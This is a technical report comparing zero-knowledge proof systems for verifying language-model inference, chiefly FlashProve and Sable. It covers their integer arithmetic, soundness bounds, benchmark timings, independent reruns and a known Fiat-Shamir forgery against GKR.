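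A better-tuned baseline would raise the overhead. FlashProve's 110 tokens per second and the two overhead factors imply that vLLM processed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. With 17 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter, that is at most 18 per cent of the H100's rated speed of roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. No server reaches the full rate, and spreading a mixture of experts over eight GPUs makes it especially hard to approach. But if a provider's own software reached a third of the rated speed, the overhead would be about 180-fold.

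The comparison also involves two versions of the model, since FlashProve starts from 4-bit weights and vLLM used 8-bit ones. The factor therefore measures the overhead of adding proofs to a provider's existing service, not how much slower it is to prove a computation than to rerun it.

Verification takes about 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds with one, so extra cores barely help. This is practical for an auditor who examines selected replies. A customer who sends thousands of requests a day would need to check a sample or leave a computer running, because 4,000 proofs would take one core almost a day to verify and take up 75 GB.

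### What Lean establishes

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. 杨 attributes most of the work to Claude, from the code to the 114-page protocol paper. According to Constantin, the team turned to the proof language Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. In Lean, a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean files make up 95.2 per cent of the repository, or almost 400 MB.

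The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (proofs from an honest prover pass), sound and zero-knowledge. People have to read the definitions and the statements of the main theorems, but not the hundreds of megabytes of intermediate steps. If the definition of a correct inference left out the router's choice, for example, a provider could run the wrong experts even if the soundness proof had no errors.

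The repository contains two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but a Lean proof shows that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but they could still disagree on a proof designed to exploit a bug. In important cases, a customer could check the proof with both.

Anthropic also warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match exactly. Pogorelec explains that someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended protocol by hand, and the repository includes an interactive visualizer for this. No part of the prover, which is written in C++ and Nvidia's GPU language CUDA, is formally verified.

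A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, because soundness has to hold against any prover, including a deliberately altered one. But zero knowledge depends on the prover drawing fresh random numbers and using them correctly, so a mistake there could expose the weights even if the proofs pass every check. The tests put no secrets at risk, because Maverick's weights are public. A company that wanted to use FlashProve for a closed model would have to audit the prover first.

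## Sable: exact proofs of 32-billion-parameter models on one GPU

Unlike FlashProve, Sable checks random sampling and whether a reply is complete, on models with about 30 billion parameters. Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai described the system in *Sable* in November 2026, the same month Anthropic announced FlashProve. MoonMath.ai is a seed-stage company, according to PL Network's *Moonmath (Ingonyama)*. Solberg's paper is the fullest public account of a sumcheck prover at this scale, and the code and measurement scripts are open source.

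Like DeepProve, Sable proves a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply, but it allows no error bound. The committed weights, the prompt and a random seed determine exactly one reply, and a proof for any other reply fails.

### A model with one possible answer

Ordinary language models do not have this property, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

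On a server, the order can change with the number of requests the GPU processes together. According to the post quoted by Willison (2025), this is the main reason nearly all services give varying answers to the same prompt, even without random sampling. Once a single token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text.

Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model. Weights and the inputs to matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Before each product, the model divides every row of inputs by the smallest power of two that brings all its entries into this range. For example, it divides the row (300, −92, 41) by 4, and the row becomes (75, −23, 10). The model applies the powers of two only after adding up the whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

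The prover must show that it used the smallest possible divisor, since otherwise it could round the row more coarsely than the model prescribes. To prove this, it points to an entry that would not fit with the next smaller divisor. Here that entry is 300, since 300/2 = 150 is still too large.

Sable treats softmax the same way. zkLLM let the prover choose among several shifts of the scores, but in Sable the shift must be the highest score in the row. For the scores 5, 9 and 7, the prover subtracts each from 9 to get 4, 0 and 2, then looks up the exponentials of −4, 0 and −2 in a table. If it claimed that 7 was the highest, the difference for the second score would be −2, and the table has no entry for negative differences. If it claimed 10, it could not point to a token with that score.

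For random sampling, the customer sends a random number with the request. The seed is a hash of this number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the provider can't choose the seed. Suppose three tokens have sampling weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the seed gives the random fraction 0.7. Multiplying 0.7 by the total weight of 10 gives 7, which falls in the second token's range from 6 up to 9, so that token is chosen. The proof confirms this choice. A provider could still refuse to answer until a customer's random number led to a reply the provider liked, so customers have to keep count of refusals.

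The proof also shows that the reply ends with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, so the shortened "Yes" from the FlashProve example would fail this check.

### False equations that hold modulo p

Sable computes modulo the 31-bit prime KoalaBear, p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach almost 2²⁹, about a quarter of p, and rounding this sum requires even larger numbers.

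The danger is easier to see modulo 97. Suppose the prover has to divide 20 by 10 and round the result to q. As in zkLLM, it shows that 20 = 10·q + r, with a remainder r between −5 and 4. The right answer is q = 2 with r = 0. But 117 equals 20 modulo 97, and 117 = 10·12 − 3, so q = 12 with r = −3 also passes the check.

A second lookup can rule this out by restricting q to values from −4 to 4. Then 10·q + r lies between −45 and 44. If the number to be divided lies in the same range, it differs from 10·q + r by at most 89, so the two can agree modulo 97 only if they are equal.

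The same thing can happen in Sable's normalization step, where the prover writes the sum of the squares in a row as a power of two times a 16-bit number. It then looks up the reciprocal square root of the 16-bit number. A sum of 130,050 is 4·32,512 with a remainder of 2. However,

130,050 · 2¹⁴ = p + 32,767,

so modulo p the prover could also claim that the sum is 32,767/2¹⁴, or about 2. The row would then seem to have a length of 1.4 instead of 361, and the normalized values would be about 255 times too large. An additional lookup blocks this by allowing such upward scaling only for sums below 2¹⁶.

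Solberg lists bounds for more than 30 kinds of relation. Some leave little room, since values of up to 2³⁰·⁹ take up 94 per cent of the range below p. Other sums have to be split. For example, the model adds up attention-weighted values in blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block's total before adding it to the others.

Such gaps are easy to overlook. During development, before Solberg added one of the bounds, a randomized search found false results that would have passed. The test suite now includes forgeries of this kind. In one, a false scale in the attention layers would have changed every token a small test model generated. Solberg proved on paper that the bounds are sufficient and that each step has only one valid result, but the proof is not machine-checked, whereas FlashProve's protocol has a proof in Lean.

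### One sumcheck for constraints and lookups

Most sumcheck systems prove the constraints with a zerocheck and the lookups with a separate LogUp-GKR proof. Sable merges the zerocheck with the last step of LogUp-GKR.

In LogUp-GKR's tree of fractions, two looked-up values a and b contribute

1/(X − a) + 1/(X − b) = (2X − a − b) / ((X − a)(X − b)).

The proof works down from the root of the tree to claims about these numerators and denominators. Each claim gives the value of a sum over all pairs y, weighted by eq(r,y) for a random point r. A zerocheck similarly claims that the weighted sum of the constraint errors is zero. Sable therefore uses the same r for both, combines the claims with random weights, and proves the result with one sumcheck.

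The values a and b can be expressions rather than columns in the prover's table. In the division example, the prover can look up the remainder as 20 − 10·q, so it only has to commit to q. The drawback is that the polynomials in the largest of these sumchecks have degree 8 to 10, so each round takes more computation.

**Splitting the lookups.** LogUp needs fewer than p lookups, because otherwise forbidden values can cancel out. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B needs about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Eagen and Haböck's way around this restriction also works with LogUp-GKR, but Solberg instead split the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own column of multiplicities. The 16,384-token proof has 726 chunks.

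The prover adds up the chunks' equations with random weights to avoid a separate proof for every chunk. Without the weights, splitting would achieve nothing, because forbidden values in different chunks could still cancel. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97 and a prover hides 97 copies of the forbidden value 8, with 96 in one chunk and one in another. The chunks contain the fractions 96/(X − 8) and 1/(X − 8), whose plain sum is 97/(X − 8), or zero modulo 97. With weights of 2 and 5, the sum is 197/(X − 8), or 3/(X − 8) modulo 97, which is not zero and so exposes the cheating.

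### Working through the model twice

Sable commits to rounded values and softmax weights but not to the results of matrix products, because sumchecks reduce claims about those results to claims about their inputs. The record of all intermediate values for 16,384 tokens would take several terabytes, far more than the GPU or the server can hold.

The prover therefore runs the model forward, commits to each layer's values and then discards all but the rows that pass from one layer to the next. Once it has committed to everything, it can draw the random X for the lookups. It then works backward from the reply to the prompt, as in GKR, and recomputes each layer when it gets there. Recomputing a layer takes only about 42 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens. At the end, the prover computes each layer a third time to open the entries that the verifier's random queries select.

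An earlier version needed two more passes because the final opening proof combined data from all layers at once. Solberg now combines the data within each layer while it is still in memory, which made proving 8 to 12.5 per cent faster.

For short inputs, the GPU spent much of its time waiting. Proving one layer takes several thousand sumcheck rounds, and the prover needs a new hash before each round can continue. Originally the main processor computed these hashes, so every round required a transfer from the GPU and back. Sable now computes them on the GPU. It also records the sequence of GPU operations for one layer and replays it for the others, so the main processor doesn't have to issue each operation again. Replaying reduced the time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds. At 16,384 tokens it saved only about 1 per cent because the GPU was already busy.

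Delayed reduction, which also helped Jolt, brought a further gain by raising the rate of multiplications in the field used for most challenges from 255 to 371 billion per second. Solberg estimates that Jolt's other methods for small numbers would gain only about 1 per cent. Those methods require polynomials with small coefficients, and Sable's coefficients are random elements of a large field.

The prover could probably still be made faster. Before building it, Solberg estimated its speed from operation counts and hardware data. A version of this estimate for the GPU used in the tests gives 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384, compared with measured times of 92.5 and 397.5 seconds.

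### Measurements

Solberg ran the tests on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB of memory. Each input consisted of random tokens followed by 16 tokens that the model generated. A prompt of ordinary text took the same time. The "overhead" column compares the proving time with the time Solberg's own program takes to run the integer model on the same input.

| Model | Tokens | Proving | Overhead | Proof size | Verification |
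|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | 135 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253.1 s | 45 | 239 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 | 346 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53 | 165 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 50 | 477 MiB | 55.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17 | 106 MiB | 20.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 21 | 220 MiB | 29.5 s |

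The times exclude committing to the weights, which the provider does once per model, and compiling, which takes about 24 minutes on each new machine. As with Attestable's prover, four short sequences take less time to prove than one long sequence of the same total length. A proof for eight sequences of 4,096 tokens or one of 32,768 did not fit in the GPU's memory.

At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, and the proof for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

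A provider would compare Sable with the fastest software it could use instead. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, took about 1.06 seconds to process the 4,096-token input when running Qwen2.5-32B with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Relative to that time, Sable's overhead is a factor of about 90.

The overhead would again be lower for a request with a long reply, since this input contains hardly any reply. SGLang took about 21 seconds for a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512 when it handled one request at a time. A proof for all 4,608 tokens would take about 104 seconds at the proving speed for 4,096, or about five times as long. But providers process many requests together, and with 32 at once, SGLang needed about 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request. The proof would then take about 74 times as long.

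### The mixture of experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. In every layer, the router selects eight of 128 experts. FlashProve's check works for a single selected expert. With eight, the prover identifies the lowest-scoring selected expert. The proof then shows that every selected expert scored at least as high as that one, that no unselected expert scored higher, and that exactly eight were selected. Ties go to the expert with the lower number, so only one selection is valid even when scores are equal.

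Each token uses only about a tenth of the model's parameters, but the proof for 4,096 tokens takes 70 per cent as long as the one for Qwen3-32B. Solberg explains that using fewer experts per token does not reduce the work for attention or the weight commitment.

The overhead of 17 is low mainly because the baseline is slow. Solberg's program takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with this model, five times as long as with Qwen3-32B. The overhead is 41 when compared with the time to read a 4,096-token prompt.

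### What exactness costs in accuracy

As with DeepProve, a provider has to serve the integer model itself. The table compares the integer model with the 16-bit floating-point original and with an FP8 version. "Same token" is the share of positions in the WikiText-2 dataset at which a model's highest-scoring token matches the original's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

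| Model | Version | Perplexity | Same token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 5.15 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 7.44 | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 8.46 | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
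| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer model outputs a different token from the original at 11 to 18 per cent of positions, but it loses at most 1.7 percentage points on the two tests. Many of the different tokens are evidently as good as the originals. Still, FP8 loses at most half a point and can be used without a proof.

Part of the drop in GSM8K accuracy comes from a change in answer style. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and in both versions these answers were wrong more often than the rest.

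Solberg looked for the cause of the gap in perplexity by making individual steps more precise. In Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys in attention removed 37 per cent of the gap. A more precise softmax made no difference. But with 12 bits, the attention scores would no longer fit into the table of exponentials, so the prover would have to round each score first. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30 per cent at 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent at 16,384.

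Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys added no overhead and removed 23 per cent of the gap in Qwen3-32B and 53 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B does not use this division yet.

Serving the integer model is not much slower than serving the FP8 version. With 32 requests at once, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generated 429 tokens per second, compared with 542 for FP8 in SGLang. Processing the prompts took 2.7 times as long as with FP8.

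The integer model also has no defined output if certain values leave their permitted range, so the prover then has to abort. This did not happen in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences meant to provoke it. Someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that causes this.

### Who could use the proofs

Sable is not zero-knowledge, and its proofs gradually reveal the weights. The prover encodes each column of 2²³ weights as a Reed–Solomon codeword of 2²⁴ numbers, any half of which is enough to recover the column. Each proof opens 612 of these numbers at random. According to Solberg, an observer would have half of them after about 19,000 proofs. One GPU, taking 92.5 seconds per proof, would produce that many in about 20 days.

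The overflow bounds assume that all committed weights lie between −127 and 127, but the proof does not check this. With an open model, anyone can check it by recomputing the commitment from the published weights. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to prove the range separately, and Solberg has not built such a proof.

The proofs also reveal intermediate values for every sequence they cover, and the verifier needs all the prompts and replies. A provider therefore can't combine different customers' requests in one proof unless an auditor with access to all of them checks it. Combining four requests lowers the price from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per request.

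Sable's security level is about 103 bits, 30 of which come from a computational puzzle that an attacker must solve again for each attempt. The analysis of the commitment scheme combines several published theorems, and Solberg knows of no theorem that covers the exact combination.

For these reasons, Solberg recommends the current version only for open models and for auditors or customers who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB. Other customers would need recursion, which produces a short zero-knowledge proof that the long proof passes verification.

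The verifier mostly computes hashes, so Solberg first reduced their number from 17.8 million to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof. Sable can already prove these hashes, which would add 5 to 12 seconds at the paper's reported 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds per hash. Sable cannot yet prove the verifier's 11 million extension-field multiplications, and Solberg still has to connect the parts and build the zero-knowledge layers.

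## How the benchmarks compare and who has checked them

Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, and zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a model less than half that size. To put such results on one scale, *Sable* divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

803 s / (13 billion × 2,048) = 30.2 picoseconds

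per parameter and token. (A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.) The unit roughly follows the amount of arithmetic, which grows in proportion to both numbers. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, the ones that a token actually uses. FlashProve's batch of 24 windows took 223 seconds with about 16.2 billion active parameters, which comes to 0.56 picoseconds.

Solberg calculated the values for zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable. The other three values come from the same division. The zkGPT value is based on an assumed input of 32 tokens, the length used in Qu and colleagues' matrix tests.

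| System and model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Picoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 253 s | 0.48 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 84.7 s | 6.27 |
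| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | 30.2 |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 32 | 16 CPU cores | 21.8 s | 5,500 |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 512 | 24 CPU cores | 7.6 min | 7,200 |
| zkPyTorch, Llama-3 8B | 65 | 1 CPU core | 166 min | 19,000 |

The DeepProve row uses the repository's figures. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute, which would make the value about 2,800 picoseconds. Their result for Gemma 3 can't be placed on the scale because the abstract does not give the model's size. If Attestable's rates of 53 and 77 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model count every input token, they correspond to 0.61 and 0.42 picoseconds.

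### What the number hides

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40,000, but much of that difference does not come from the proof systems. zkLLM's own results vary widely. On the same type of GPU and with 2,048 tokens, it needed 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token for LLaMa-2-13B and 289 for OPT-125M. When Qu and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 with their short input, it took 15.8 seconds, or about 4,000 picoseconds per parameter per token. Small models and short inputs do worse on this measure because some of the work depends on the weights and not on the tokens, and because small jobs leave a GPU partly idle. Results for GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to how the same prover would perform on a large model.

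The CPU results also depend on the number of cores. Multiplying each result by the number of cores used gives 19,000 core-picoseconds for zkPyTorch, 88,000 for zkGPT and 172,000 for DeepProve, which moves zkPyTorch from last place to first. This does not show that zkPyTorch is the most efficient, because it ran a model 65 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models tend to do better on this measure.

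On GPUs, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token for dense models. Solberg points out that the RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed, so the method itself probably accounts for at most an 11- to 18-fold speedup. Hardware matters less in the comparison with FlashProve, because the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100 are about equal for this kind of work in Solberg's cost model.

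Context length matters more there because the unit doesn't count the work for attention. Sable took 0.48 picoseconds for 16,384 tokens split into four sequences and 0.75 for the same number in one sequence, where attention is about half of the work. FlashProve's windows of 1,024 tokens avoid most of the attention work. But FlashProve's time, unlike Sable's, includes zero knowledge.

For mixtures of experts, the ranking can depend on whether the proving time is divided by the active parameters or by all of them. Sable's figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall from 6.27 picoseconds to 0.68 if all 30.5 billion parameters counted, which is almost exactly Sable's figure for a dense model. FlashProve's would fall from 0.56 to 0.02. Both ways of counting are valid, since part of a prover's work grows with the active parameters and part with all of them.

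The times also leave out work the provider does once per model. zkLLM's commitment to LLaMa-2-13B took 986 seconds, so a provider who wanted only one proof would need 67 picoseconds per parameter per token instead of 30.2. FlashProve's commitment took 2,324 seconds, which is negligible per batch if the provider uses the commitment for all 688,127 batches it allows.

Overhead factors have similar problems. FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 and Sable's of about 90 are measured against different baselines. FlashProve's baseline is the time to process prompts, while Sable's also includes generating 16 tokens. SGLang takes 0.46 seconds to process Sable's 4,096-token prompt and about 0.6 seconds to generate the 16 tokens. Relative to prompt processing alone, Sable's overhead is about 200.

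### What each proof covers

A fast prover may simply be proving less. The table lists what the measured versions established.

| System | Zero knowledge | Arithmetic | Statement | Longest input tested by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Yes | Tolerance in softmax | One pass, without embeddings or token choice | 2,048 |
| zkGPT | Not included in the timing | Exact rounding, approximate GELU | One pass, without embeddings or token choice | 32 |
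| DeepProve | Unclear | Tolerance in some steps | Every token of a greedy reply | 1,024 |
| zkPyTorch | Optional, not stated for the test | Integers and lookup tables | Optimized for one output token | 65 |
| FlashProve | Yes | Integer model | One token, or all tokens with a looser test | 1,024 |
| Sable | No | Integer model with one valid result per step | Every token, sampling and the end of the reply | 16,384 |

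The length listed for DeepProve is a recent result. According to Lagrange, DeepProve's first GPT-2 runs covered 10 tokens, and later runs on the same hardware covered 1,024.

The systems also differ in how much computation an attacker would need to forge a proof. Qu and colleagues put the security of zkGPT's elliptic curve, BN254, at around 100 bits. Sable reaches about 103 bits and FlashProve aims for 128. Higher security usually slows the prover because it requires larger fields or more openings.

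### How much evidence supports each result

Company announcements are the weakest evidence because they rarely describe a test that someone else could repeat. Lagrange, for example, advertises proof generation "upto 1000x faster" than unnamed leading competitors. A paper that describes its method is stronger evidence. Peer review adds experts who look for gaps, though they usually read the paper without running the software.

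Some conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee tries to run the software and reproduce the main results. zkGPT appeared at USENIX Security 2025, a leading security conference. Its paper links to the code in Zenodo, a public archive, but does not report the result of an artifact evaluation.

The most useful check is for someone else to run the code. Most people who do this are building a rival system, so they have a reason to tune their own program more carefully than the one they compare it with. Their results are most convincing where the other system performs better.

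| System | Publication | Code | Runs by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Company posts | None | None known |
| zkPyTorch | Preprint | Compiler not public in December 2025 | None known |
| FlashProve | Company paper | Public | None known |
| Sable | Preprint | Public, with measurement scripts | None known |
| DeepProve | Peer-reviewed paper | Public | Small networks and parts of language models |
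| zkLLM | Peer-reviewed paper | Partly public | GPT-2, by a competitor |
| zkGPT | Peer-reviewed paper | Public | GPT-2, by a competitor |
| ZKML | Peer-reviewed paper | Public | GPT-2, by a competitor |
| zkCNN | Peer-reviewed paper | Public | Several networks, by three groups |

The systems with the best results have the least outside confirmation. For FlashProve and Sable, this is partly because they appeared only in November 2026. Solberg compared the two, but took FlashProve's figures from its developers and used zkLLM's published time of 803 seconds instead of running zkLLM on the newer GPU.

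### Reruns of zkCNN and DeepProve

Some of the best evidence for sumcheck comes from a team that uses something else. Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues (2025), in *Bionetta*, presented a prover built on Groth16 and compared it with several others on a 16-thread Intel server. These are the proving times in seconds for the three networks that zkCNN supported:

| Network | zkCNN | Bionetta | ZKML | EZKL |
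|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with 2 million parameters | 3.45 | 3.05 | 1,100 | 1,310 |
| LeNet-5 | 1.05 | 3.75 | 185 | 535 |
| Reduced VGG-11 | 4.10 | 7.70 | 1,580 | 2,650 |

zkCNN, the only sumcheck system in the table, was 176 to 646 times faster than ZKML and EZKL, which both use the Plonk-style system Halo2. It also beat Bionetta on two of the three networks, even though Bionetta had an easier task. Bionetta requires public weights and writes them into the circuit as constants, so multiplying by them adds no constraints. zkCNN can keep the weights secret.

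These results conflict with *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey which reports that ZKML proves convolutional networks up to five times faster than earlier systems, naming zkCNN and vCNN. The fivefold speedup may be over vCNN rather than zkCNN. Zakharov and colleagues also ran ZKML from a repository that dates from 2022 and may lack later optimizations, but these would have to make ZKML almost a thousand times faster for it to prove five times faster than zkCNN.

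In *zkComposer*, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the chip company AMD ran zkCNN on the larger VGG-16. It took 67 seconds on a 192-core server and produced a 345 KB proof. *Toward Web 4.0* gives the original results as 88.3 seconds and 341 KB, so the rerun supports them.

Verification times are less consistent. The zkComposer team measured 2.3 milliseconds for VGG-16, while Zakharov and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds for the smaller VGG-11. The two groups probably timed different steps, because a 600-fold difference is too large to come from a slower processor.

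Zakharov and colleagues also tested an early version of DeepProve. They confirmed that it was faster than EZKL, but its proofs reached several megabytes even for small networks, and its outputs differed significantly from those of the original models. It did not support ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2, two common image classifiers. Lagrange later reported almost unchanged accuracy for language models, which is hard to reconcile with these numerical errors, although the networks and the software were different.

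### Reruns of the language-model provers

zkGPT did much worse in its rerun than in its own paper. With 32 threads, the number Qu and colleagues used, the zkComposer team measured 146.9 seconds for an input of 64 tokens. Doubling the published 21.8 seconds to allow for the longer input gives about 44 seconds, so the rerun was more than three times slower, on a newer processor.

Part of the difference may come from what each team timed. The zkComposer team included the commitment to the model's weights, whereas Qu and colleagues' breakdown lists only commitments to intermediate results. Memory may also have contributed. The rerun used 240 GB, more than the 200 GB in Qu and colleagues' server, and the zkComposer team found that threads spent much of their time waiting for data. The proof took 147.7 seconds with 192 threads, no faster than with 32.

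That is about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the same machine took to run the model. The comparison with zkGPT also favors zkComposer, because the advertised speedup of 4.83 times for 64 tokens is on 192 cores, most of which zkGPT can't use. On 16 cores, zkComposer was 2.87 times faster.

The rerun also affects the comparison with DeepProve. If every row of the input counts as a token, zkGPT's published speed of 88 tokens per minute exceeds the 67 in DeepProve's repository. But at the rerun's speed of 26 tokens per minute on 192 cores, DeepProve is 2.6 times as fast, or 6.7 times at the paper's rate. So which is faster depends on which measurement of zkGPT is right, and no one has published a test of both on the same machine.

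Only Qu and colleagues have rerun zkLLM. Their test shows that the code works on GPT-2 but can't confirm the result for LLaMa-2-13B. They also ran ZKML and the interactive system by Lu and others. The 112 seconds they report for the interactive system include about 36 seconds to send 2.24 GB of data over a network of 500 megabits per second, so zkGPT's fivefold lead over it would shrink on a faster network. For the system by Hao and others, they only added up published figures.

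ZKML's GPT-2 result is the best confirmed, because a competitor and two of ZKML's original developers measured times within about 12 per cent of each other. Qu and colleagues measured 4,026 seconds, and Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) measured 3,601 in *ZKTorch*. Chen and Kang had helped develop ZKML.

Their new system, ZKTorch, proved GPT-2 in 599 seconds without using sumcheck. It breaks the model into basic operations, proves each one with a specialized protocol, and uses random combinations to merge the proofs into one. This approach lets it handle 61 types of layers and all the models in the edge category of MLPerf, a standard benchmark suite for machine learning.

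However, the language models had inputs of only one or two tokens. Proving one token of LLaMa-2-7B took 2,646 seconds, or 378,000 picoseconds per parameter and token. With a single token there is only one attention score, and its softmax is always 1, so the test hardly exercised softmax, the function that zkLLM's designers found hardest. Chen and colleagues left zkLLM out of their comparison because it runs on GPUs, and ruled out EZKL based on published times. They also compared the size of their ResNet-50 proof, 85 KB, with zkCNN's published proof size for VGG-16, a different network.

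There is even less to check in two other claims. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, describe a system that builds a model's proof from reusable parts. They say in the abstract that it outperforms earlier end-to-end approaches, but give no times there. The 68-second figure for NanoZK, another recent prover, on a transformer block as wide as GPT-2's is a projection. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NanoZK's developers measured complete blocks only up to a sixth of that width and estimated the rest, including the speedup from a GPU.

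### The search for a neutral benchmark

An early common test came from Modulus Labs in January 2023, though the paper describing it did not appear in a cryptography archive until 2026. Cao and colleagues ran the same set of plain neural networks on Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN, and measured proving time and memory as the networks grew. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) evidently summarizes this comparison. zkCNN handled larger models best and was in the top two throughout for both time and memory.

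Modulus Labs also had an interest in the results. Cao and colleagues concluded by arguing for a custom prover, and a year later the company presented Remainder, which, like zkCNN, uses GKR. But they had no prover of their own to promote when they ran the tests, and later measurements by Zakharov and colleagues support similar conclusions.

Academic comparisons since then have covered other systems. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions one by Keršič and others that tested EZKL and Orion in a complete blockchain deployment, but neither is a GKR prover. An Ethereum Foundation project timed Expander and Binius64 on hash functions, not neural networks. There seems to be no independent benchmark of zkLLM, DeepProve, FlashProve and Sable.

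Such a benchmark would have to use the same model, GPU, input length and security level for every system, and specify whether the proof must hide the weights and cover every token. MLPerf's models alone are not enough, because they can be tested on one-token inputs, as in ZKTorch. Lagrange Labs describes the layer-by-layer benchmarks in DeepProve's repository as reproducible, and if they are, DeepProve would be easier to include.

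### Fast proofs of false statements

None of these timings shows that a verifier rejects false proofs. A benchmark normally uses an honest prover, whose proofs still pass if a developer has forgotten a constraint, and the omission makes the program faster. Lookups took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds in zkGPT's test, so a version that accidentally left out half of them would take about 16 seconds. Its proofs would look the same to the customer, but a dishonest provider could choose some of the rounded values freely.

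Finding such gaps requires deliberate forgeries. Solberg's tests of Sable include some. In one, a hash computation had a false byte and all the arithmetic had been adjusted to match, but the lookups caught it. Many other design choices slightly weaken a proof without breaking it. For example, to look up several values at once, a prover merges them using random numbers. Drawing one number and using its powers is convenient, but Solberg shows that this loses three bits of security for eight values. Sable instead draws a separate number for each value.

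Peer review and FlashProve's Lean proof both cover the protocol on paper, so neither can rule out a mistake in the fast verifier that customers run. An independent security audit could look for such mistakes, but there seems to be no public audit of a language-model prover.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements with GKR after the Fiat-Shamir transform, a standard method that many systems share. In the interactive protocol, the verifier picks a random point r after seeing the claimed output and checks the output only at r. After the transform, r is a hash of the prover's commitment and the claimed output, which a circuit can also compute.

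Suppose the prover claims that a circuit outputs two zeros. The circuit really computes r from its input and outputs r and r − 1. At the point r, the multilinear extension of the real output is

(1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) = 0,

exactly as for two zeros. With r = 10, for example, the outputs are 10 and 9, and −9·10 + 10·9 = 0. The false claim survives the first check, and the prover can complete all the remaining steps honestly. A larger field does not help, because the attack doesn't depend on luck.

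The attack works only if the attacker chooses the circuit and the circuit has enough layers to compute the hash. Developers can limit the circuits they accept or make the hash too deep for those circuits to compute, for instance by applying it many times. A general-purpose GKR prover that accepts any circuit needs this protection most. An ordinary published transformer does not compute the hash of its own proof, so the attack does not directly threaten a customer who knows which model the proof is about.

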